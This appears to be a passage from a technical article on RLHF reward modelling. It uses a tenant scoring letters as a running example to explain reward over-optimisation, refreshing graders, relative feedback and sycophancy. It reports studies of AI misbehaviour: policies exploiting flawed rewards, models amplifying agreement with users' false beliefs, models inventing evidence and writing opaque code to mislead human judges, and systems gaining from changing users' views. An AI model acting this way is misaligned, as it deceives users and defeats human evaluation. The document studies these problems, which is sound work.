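Suppose the tenant's first-round letters are all either 100 or 150 words long. She gives the shorter ones 60 out of 100 and the longer ones 75, because the longer ones explain how long the boiler has been out. A very simple reward model fits a straight line through these two scores, so each extra word adds 0.3 points. Her real preference peaks at 200 words and then falls, because longer letters are tedious to read.

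| Length of letter | Teacher's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60 | 60 |
| 150 words | 75 | 75 |
| 200 words | 80 | 90 |
| 300 words | 60 | 120 |

The reward model exactly matches the teacher's score for every letter it was fitted to. As training makes the letters longer, the teacher's scores and the learned reward rise together until the letters reach 200 words. Beyond that length, the reward keeps rising while the teacher's scores fall. Training past the point where a higher learned reward still means a higher score from the teacher is called over-optimisation.

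The problem is distribution shift, meaning that the policy now writes letters unlike the ones the reward model learned from. The tenant made no mistakes, and scoring more letters of 100 and 150 words would not help. If she scores some letters of 200 and 300 words and the developer refreshes the reward model by fitting a new line to those alone, the line will slope down, which is right for the current policy. But the new line will give a 100-word letter 100 points, when she would give it 60.

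### How far a policy can follow a fixed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before its gains turn into losses. (REFUEL comes from a different Gao.) Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies on the small models' rewards and checked the results with the gold model.

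They expressed the distance between the new policy and the original one as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how fast the gain shrinks. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. If the formula still holds that far out, the score falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

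Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and picks the response with the highest reward out of n. For this method, the formula was d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The tenant's 400 letters, ranked in groups of four, contain only 600 comparisons. However, the reward models tested came from GPT-3, and a current model may need fewer examples because it can already grade a letter from written instructions.

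The shape of the curve also shows what kind of error is responsible. If the learned reward were the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, responses with a higher reward would still have higher true scores on average, though the difference would be smaller than it seemed, as with the teacher's own scores. Such error slows progress but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, and give the same example of answer length.

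The curves would probably look worse with a human teacher. The labels always favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so they contained no mistakes, and the gold model resembled the small models trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment does not model any gap between what people choose and what they want.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the over-optimisation.

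A larger first batch of scores helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a simple theory treats the quality of responses as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy stays within a KL divergence of K and has M comparisons to learn from, its gain can be no more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The experiments had a similar pattern, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, although they selected responses from a fixed policy and didn't train one.

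The theory assumes that someone chose all the pairs before learning anything about their quality. This assumption fails when the second round's letters come from a policy trained on the first round's scores. The slow growth is therefore a limit on collecting all the pairs at the start, and it may not apply to a teacher who works in rounds.

### Collecting new judgements during training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training instead of being spread throughout it. This version did poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

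Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 dialogue work, with its repeated rounds of fresh human choices, as the preferable way to limit over-optimisation. They also used their formula to estimate how much refreshing helps. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every new reward model is as good for its own round as the first one was, the total gain is

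k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The benefit of refreshing is therefore βd ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same benefit but doubles the teacher's work. Refreshing doesn't change α, so it would not remove the part of the loss that comes from random error. Collecting more scores would reduce that part.

This is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It also holds the total distance fixed. If each round instead ran to its own peak, the formula would give k times the gain of one round. That growth can't continue for long, because there is a limit to how good a letter can be.

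Refreshing the reward also causes a problem for the update algorithm. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference-based learning, points out that refitting the reward during training makes it non-stationary. The same letter might score 70 one day and 60 the next. Algorithms such as PPO use a critic that has learned to predict the old rewards, so its baselines are wrong when the reward changes. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this particular problem.

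### When unlimited data is not enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that standard training can miss the best policy however much data the first round provides. Let L_π(θ) be the average error of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of responses from policy π. With unlimited data from the original policy, training finds the weights θ₁ that minimise this error for the original policy. But the update needs the weights θ₂ that minimise it for the current policy, and by definition

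L_current(θ₁) ≥ L_current(θ₂)

The two sides are normally equal only at the first update. After that, more data from the original policy gives a more precise estimate of θ₁, which is the wrong target. The gradients from it are also wrong, so training may settle on a policy that isn't the best one.

The argument assumes that the reward model can't match the teacher's preferences exactly. A language model gives every possible letter some probability, so unlimited first-round data would include a few 300-word letters. A flexible enough reward model would learn from them and be right at every length, so it wouldn't matter which policy wrote the data. But a straight line fits the common lengths and misses the rare ones. Real reward models are far more flexible than a line, though a teacher's taste is also more complicated than a preference for 200 words. With a few hundred letters from one person,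 lack of data is probably a larger problem than the reward model's limited flexibility.

Ackermann and colleagues propose to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. Each pair gets the weight

w = [p_current(y₁) × p_current(y₂)] / [p_original(y₁) × p_original(y₂)]

If the current policy is five times as likely as the original to write one letter in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts ten times. On average, this weighting turns the error on the old data into the error on the current policy's responses, without new scores from the teacher.

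Weighting can let a few pairs dominate. Suppose the tenant has judged 400 pairs, and 10 of them now count 30 times each while the other 390 count a tenth each. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 13 pairs. Her mistakes on those 10 pairs would then largely determine the reward. If the policy has started writing letters unlike any she has seen, no weighting of the old pairs can show whether she would like the new letters.

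### How well reweighting worked

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, where each response was a point on a plane and the reward model was a tiny network. With standard training, the policy improved and then stalled. It came close to the best possible result when they refit the reward model twice with reweighting.

They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took the place of people, both for labelling about 278,000 pairs and for judging the results. They refitted the learned reward after every 100,000 training responses. These are the percentages of comparisons with a reference response that each policy won:

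| Task and model | Before training | Standard training | Reweighted, two stages | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short requests, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
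| Short requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains on summaries are large and consistent, although only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The refits increased training time by about a fifth.

It is much less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.9, so the refitted reward models were trained on nearly the same data as the first. The method also changes the KL penalty at each stage, so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, changing only the KL penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6%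 with two stages and 71.7% with three.

Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the looser penalty. Weakening the penalty throughout helped less. Ackermann and colleagues did not compare their method with a refit that weighted every pair equally, so some of the remaining gain could come from switching to a reward model with different flaws.

Moving the reference would also be riskier with a human teacher, because the effects of her scoring habits would then compound from round to round. In these experiments the judge's preferences defined quality, so the judge had no bad habits for the policy to exploit.

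### A grader that keeps learning from an expert

Reweighting is meant to keep the old scores usable. Ye and Benton instead collected new scores for their stories and alignment plans. Theirs is probably the closest experiment to training in rounds on a human teacher's scores, although a language model took the place of the human expert. The learned reward came from a copy of the small model that wrote the responses.

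In the version with fine-tuning, Ye and Benton repeated these steps:

1. The expert grades a first batch of responses, with written reasoning as well as a score out of 100.
2. The small grader learns to reproduce those gradings, reasoning included.
3. The policy trains on the grader's scores for a few hundred updates.
4. The expert grades fresh responses from the new policy, the grader learns from them, and the policy continues from where it was.

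The other version changed the grader's instructions but not its weights. The expert model wrote rubrics based on ten graded examples, and the best few became the grader's new prompt. The developers returned to the expert model whenever the scores it gave the policy had fallen.

The table gives the share of the possible gain that each version recovered, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores with on the order of 100,000 gradings:

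| Grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics from the expert's gradings | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 gradings, then 1,500 per refresh | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on 6,000 gradings, then 3,000 per refresh | – | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on 9,000 gradings, then 4,500 per refresh | about 80% | – |
| Fine-tuned on 20,000 gradings, then 10,000 per refresh | 100% | – |

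Rubrics used only about 3,000 gradings in total for the stories, but they stopped helping after the first refresh. For the plans, they were no better than the untrained grader. Most of the 3,000 gradings for the stories went into choosing between rubrics and checking the policy rather than writing the rubrics. The check alone took 100 gradings after every 50 updates. A person who needs five minutes per story would spend more than eight hours on each check.

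Fine-tuning was far more effective, but it needs a large first batch. Training on a small number of examples made the story grader agree less with the expert than it had before training, and it took thousands to reverse this. Even the least time-consuming version would take a human teacher 250 hours for the first batch of stories and 125 hours for each refresh. Scoring the same number of short letters, at 30 seconds each, would take 25 hours and 12.5 hours, which one person could manage.

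### Comments held up better than scores

For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone. It had as many gradings as the version in the table with the most, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 updates of every refresh. After each refresh, the grader's scores agreed with the expert's again, but the agreement quickly declined.

A grader given only the written feedback did as well as one given both feedback and scores. It recovered about 80% of the gain with the smallest batch sizes. Unlike a score of 55, a tenant's comment such as "too long, and the landlord already knows the address" gives the grader a reason that still applies to kinds of letters the tenant hasn't seen.

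The comparison may understate how robust a scores-only grader can be. That grader gave a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of their robustness may come from reasoning about each story rather than from the content of the comments. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a human expert, whose comments would be shorter and less regular than a language model's.

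Ye and Benton also isolated the effect of the refreshes by training a new policy from scratch with each round's grader. The second- and third-round graders recovered the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had been trained only on the original policy's stories, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original policy's. The later graders agreed better on stories written after several hundred updates, presumably because they had been trained on stories from later in the process.

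### Measuring whether a reward still works

A developer would like to know whether a learned reward is still useful without training on it first. Ye and Benton tracked how well the grader's advantages agreed with the expert's. In a simplified picture of one small update, each response's probability p(y) changes by

η × p(y) × A_learned(y)

where η is the size of the step and A_learned is the response's advantage under the learned reward. The change in the expert's average score is then

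η × average of [A_learned(y) × A_expert(y)]

If the product of the learned advantage and the expert's score is positive on average, a small training step should raise the expert's score. Subtracting each prompt's average from the expert's scores doesn't change the average product, because the learned advantages for a prompt average to zero. Dividing the average product by both standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1, which Ye and Benton averaged over prompts.

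The tenant's original scores were 8, 5, 5 and 2, which give advantages of 3, 0, 0 and −3. If a reward model gives the same letters 7, 6, 4 and 3, its advantages are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The average product of the paired advantages is 3, and their correlation is 0.89. Moving the reward's zero point in a refit changes neither number.

The measure was useful for comparing similar graders. Graders with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies, and the correlation fell faster when a grader was easy to over-optimise. But the measure overestimated how much the policy would improve. In later rounds with rubrics, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores fell. When Ye and Benton added up the predicted changes over a whole run, they nearly always got an improvement, even in stretches where the policy was getting worse.

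Stories seem to improve gradually but can collapse suddenly, when the policy becomes incoherent, invents things or writes far too much. In one run the expert's scores dropped sharply at step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and switched languages. Such a collapse is hard to predict from an average over current responses. If one response in a thousand contains a trick that the reward model overrates, the trick hardly affects the correlation until training has made it common. The simplified picture also leaves out that all responses share the same weights, so making one more likely changes others.

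Random errors in a human teacher's scores would also make the correlation look lower than it is, multiplying it by the square root of the scores' reliability. If a reward model's true correlation with her taste is 0.8, the measured correlation will be about 0.61 when the reliability is 0.59, and 0.41 when it is 0.26. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 graded responses for a clear estimate, and their expert's scores for a story varied by only 4 to 5 points. The correlation can also fall when the reward model is as good as before, because the teacher's scores become less reliable as the letters become more alike.

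These results come from one or two runs of each method on two tasks. Runs with the same data but different random seeds could differ considerably, particularly in when over-optimisation began. The difference between 8% and 80% is too large for this variation to explain, but the difference between 80% and 100% may not be. The most important limitation is that the expert was a fixed language model, so its standards could not change during the experiment.

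### When to refresh, and what to keep

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval. Ye and Benton refreshed their fine-tuned graders every 250 to 800 updates and found that the exact interval mattered little. Ackermann and colleagues found that refitting every 100,000 responses worked better than refitting every 50,000 or 25,000. They think the longer interval helps because PPO's critic needs time to adjust to each new reward. If so, the result may not carry over to GRPO, which has no critic.

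The alternative is to refresh when the teacher's scores start to fall. This avoids unnecessary refreshes but requires regular checks. Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, so a developer should save the policy before each stretch of training and return to the saved version if the scores fall.

A person's scores may also be too noisy to reveal a drop in quality soon enough. Suppose the true quality of the tenant's letters has a standard deviation of 10 points, and her scoring error has a standard deviation of 17. The difference between the average scores of two batches of 100 letters then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so she would probably miss a drop of 3 points. If her scoring error were 5 points, the standard error would be 1.6. For one teacher, a fixed schedule with short stretches of training is probably safer than waiting for a clear drop.

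Some schemes collect new responses in each round but no new human judgements. RLHF Workflow, a 2024 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, samples new pairs of responses from the current model, and an existing reward model labels them. This keeps the policy's training data up to date, but the reward model still scores responses unlike those it was trained on.

Another method, Reward Learning on Policy, creates its own labels. In the version that Ackermann and colleagues tested, the policy writes ten replies to a prompt, and a program groups the replies by meaning. Replies from the largest group are labeled better than replies from any other group. On summaries, this did worse than standard training with both models, at 57.1% against 62.9% for one and 72.8% against 80.5% for the other. The most common reply isn't necessarily the one a person would prefer. If most of the tenant's letters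 cited an invented deadline, this method would reward letters that cited it.

The teacher can probably pick at random which new responses to score. Ye and Benton tried adding examples to the grader's prompt, choosing stories on which its scores varied most or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither way of choosing improved the grader's agreement with the expert.

The old scores are usually worth keeping unless the tenant's preferences have changed. Without them, the reward model can stop giving short letters low scores, as the second straight line did, and the policy may drift back to writing them. Ye and Benton's later graders still agreed with the expert about the original policy's stories, so continued fine-tuning did not noticeably erase what they had learned. But if the tenant now wants firmer letters than she did in the first round, her old scores train the reward model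 on a preference she no longer has.

### Separating the policy, the reward and the teacher

Suppose the tenant, acting as teacher, gives the model's letters an average score of 60 in round one and 70 in round four. The letters may be better, or she may have become more lenient. If the learned reward also rises, the reward model may have drifted as well. Neither average alone shows the cause, because the letters, the teacher and the reward model could all have changed between rounds.

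A fixed set of old letters holds one of the three still. The reference letters that keep the reward's scale steady can serve for this too. In round four, the tenant scores them again, mixed with new letters that answer the same prompts and without any sign of which are which. The original reward model also scores both groups. The averages might look like this:

| Judge | Round-one letters | Round-four letters |
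|---|---|---|
| Teacher in round one | 60 | – |
| Teacher in round four | 66 | 70 |
| Reward model from round one | 60 | 82 |

The old letters have not changed, so the 6 extra points they receive must come from a change in the teacher's scoring. The other 4 points come from the policy. The reward model's scores rise by 22 points, of which 18 are its own error on the new letters. It still matches her original scores for the old letters, which suggests distribution shift. If a later reward model also scored the old letters wrongly, the refit would be the more likely cause.

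Averages can also hide a change in ranking, so the developer should check how well the learned reward correlates with the teacher's scores within each group. The developer can estimate the upper limit of that correlation from the teacher's two sets of scores for the old letters. If the two sets correlate at 0.59 with each other, even a perfect reward model would correlate at only about 0.77 with a single set.

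With 50 letters in each group and a scoring error of 17 points, neither result would be convincing. The teacher's 6-point change would have a standard error of 3.4 points, and the policy's 4-point improvement would have a standard error of 3.9. About 200 letters in each group would reduce the standard error of the policy's improvement to 2 points. With a scoring error of 5 points, 50 letters in each group would be enough to detect the teacher's change but not quite enough to detect the policy's improvement.

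The reference letters must stay out of the reward model's training data, since otherwise it could memorise their scores. They also go out of date. By round ten, the letters from round one may all be so poor that the teacher gives them nearly the same low score, so a few letters from each new round should be added to the set.

Gao and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues, and Ye and Benton did not have to separate these causes, because they used a fixed model as the teacher in all their experiments. With a human teacher, the calculation assumes that her standards have shifted equally for old and new letters, which those experiments could not test. If she has grown fond of the model's current style, she will raise her scores for the new letters more than for the old ones, and comparing them with the fixed set will make the difference look like an improvement in the policy.

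## When the model changes the teacher's judgement

The model can affect the tenant's scores in two opposite ways. As its letters improve, she may come to expect more and give the same letter a lower score. But the model may also learn to write what pleases or persuades her, and then her scores will rise faster than the quality of the letters.

### Scoring against expectations

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a virtual dog to study the effect of expectations. People on Mechanical Turk had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

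The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In its first two attempts it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. These are the scores for the first step of that attempt:

| Dog's first two attempts | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
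| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it only if the dog had done worse before.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such scores resemble an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking that action in a given situation and V is the average value of what the model currently does there. Suppose a plain, polite letter deserves 60. If the model usually writes letters worth 40, the polite letter's advantage is 20. The advantage falls to 0 when the model's usual letters are worth 60, and to −20 when they are worth 80. A teacher who scores by advantage therefore praises the polite letter while it is better than the model's usual letters and criticises it once it is worse.

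The experiment supports only part of this argument, because the scores depended on earlier behaviour but did not match the advantages. Repeating the detour should have an advantage of zero, and taking it after the best route should have a negative advantage, but people gave −18.3 and −10.8, a difference that could be chance. MacGlashan and colleagues had told people at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which may have strengthened the effect of earlier behaviour.

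An algorithm that treats relative scores as a fixed reward can abandon a correct behaviour after the trainer rewards it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, the 2009 method that learns to predict a trainer's signals. They used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying below its estimate for driving.

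Their own method, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback f where a policy gradient would have the advantage:

change in weights ∝ f × ∇ln p(a)

Any praise then makes the action more likely. COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three of them. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked.

COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback is an advantage, because V then acts as a baseline. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves this for a version that spreads feedback over recent actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the same rule with feedback limited to −1, 0 or 1.

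For the tenant's letters, relative scoring does no harm within one prompt, because the baseline cancels the effect of a rise in the teacher's expectations, just as it cancels the effect of a day when she scores strictly.

Scoring letters relative to their round's average does more damage to a learned reward that combines several rounds. Suppose the letters' true quality averages 50 in round one and 70 in round four, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the teacher scores each letter by how many points it is above or below its round's average. A reward model fitted by regression to equal numbers of letters from both rounds would raise its predicted score by only half a point for each extra point of quality. The teacher's average score would also stay the same in every round, however much the letters improved.

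The developer can correct this with the fixed set of old letters. The teacher scores them blind among the new ones, and if their average has fallen from 60 to 40, the developer can add 20 points to all her new scores.

Relative praise can also reward mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues mention earlier research in which agents that maximised total praise fell into cycles of unwanted behaviour. If the tenant gives a high score every time the model repairs a bad draft, a policy trained on the total score for a conversation could score higher by starting with a bad draft.

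### How a small preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a narrower form, agreement with a user's false belief, and work out when training increases it.

Suppose the tenant writes that the law gives her landlord three days to repair a boiler, and she is wrong. At first, 20% of the policy's replies accept her claim and 80% correct it. If people prefer an accepting reply to a correcting one 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With a KL penalty of weight β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an accepting reply by e^(0.20/β):

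| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | Replies that accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

A slight preference in the data can therefore become a strong habit in the policy.

Real rewards also vary among replies of the same kind. Let M_agree be the average of e^(r/β) over the original policy's agreeing replies, and M_correct the same average over its correcting replies. Training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by M_agree / M_correct, so sycophancy increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

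When the penalty is strong, training shifts the model towards whichever kind of reply, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh a better average for correcting replies. If the original policy almost never produces replies that accept the claim, training has very little to amplify.

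Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply. For weak training, the gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, so the reward can favour correction even when people usually choose agreement. Suppose they choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is absurd. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward favours correction. This result holds only if the reward model can match people's choices closely.

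To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from more and more samples made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Although correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, a model trained with PPO still agreed with false beliefs more often than its starting version did.

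Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the example, λ is 0.20, which brings acceptance of the false claim back to 20%. The corrected policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies no more sycophantic than the original. The correction should therefore preserve most of the rest of what the policy learned, but Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with it.

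The penalty requires a way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false, and the tenant can't flag her claim about the three days because she believes it.

### Agreement in real preference data

Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three collections of human choices. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

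| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and that much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. They consider this evidence against the simple view that people teach models to flatter them. But they did not train a policy on these choices, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that even a small preference can grow. A reward model could also learn to favor agreement with valid claims and then favor agreement with invalid ones.

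A second experiment did involve training, but a language model judge supplied the reward, so no human scored the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under 41 conditions. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, the judge used a rubric that prioritised the value in one condition and a rubric that prioritised its opposite in another. The last condition used a neutral judge.

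After 1,000 updates, models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for the neutral model. Models trained on a value had a higher rate than models trained on its opposite for all 20 values. The average gap between them grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 updates to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

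The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The wording of the rubrics explains much of the result. One rubric, written for social harmony, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

A teacher's comments could have the same effect. If the tenant asks for more supportive replies and a language model turns her comment into a rubric, as in one of Ye and Benton's methods, the rubric may reward replies that agree with her about the law.

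The summary step may add to the problem before anyone scores a reply. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference.

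The people in the descriptions were synthetic, but a summary of the tenant's preferences has much the same form. When a prompt asks about facts, the prompt writer should probably include only the preferences relevant to the reply, such as length and tone, and leave out the tenant's opinions.

### Persuading people who cannot check

A model can also win approval for wrong answers by arguing for them well. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training led models to persuade real people in this way.

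The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and a model of the same size to write programs. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one learned from human judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two very simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

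People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. They could earn more by judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
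| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests people wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

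Later work suggests that the training was not typical. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models did not see the stories, so the policy had no way to learn the right answers and the reward could only measure how plausible an argument sounded.

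Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. So the missing text prevented learning, but the original decline also depended on the model or the other settings. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

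*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many developers cut off long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it.

The results therefore suggest what can happen when the policy lacks the facts and the judge can't check them, but they don't show how often standard training teaches a model to mislead. A training loop could recreate these conditions if a summary omits whether the tenant found the legal deadline and the teacher then scores 300 letters without looking anything up.

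### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had liked it in comparison tests.

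This is the company's own explanation, and the feedback came from a very large number of users, not one teacher. But a single teacher could repeat the mistake made in the comparison tests. Like the thumbs ratings, those tests measured whether users approved, so they could not reveal that approval itself was the problem. If the tenant's scores reward flattery, she will probably also choose the more flattering version of the model when asked which she prefers.

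In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch flattery that people later regret, but it works less well if the model can change what satisfies them.

### Earlier standards or later ones

Suppose the tenant preferred friendly letters in round one and prefers firm ones in round four. She may have changed her mind because two friendly letters went unanswered and a firm one got the boiler repaired, or because the model kept telling her that landlords ignore polite tenants and she came to believe it. Her scores could be identical in both cases.

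Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the model's actions can change. A developer then has to choose which θ should judge each action. Two simple choices are

real-time reward = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t), where θt is the person's state of mind at step t

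initial reward = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t), where θ0 is the state of mind at the start

Real-time reward can give a system an incentive to change the person. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first one scores −100 but makes him a believer, and each later one scores 100. Over three or more steps, the best strategy is always to convert him.

Initial reward removes this incentive but can lock a person into old views. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wanted at the start. If Charlie approved of unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A letter-writing model trained only on the tenant's first scores would keep writing friendly letters after she had learned that they didn't work.

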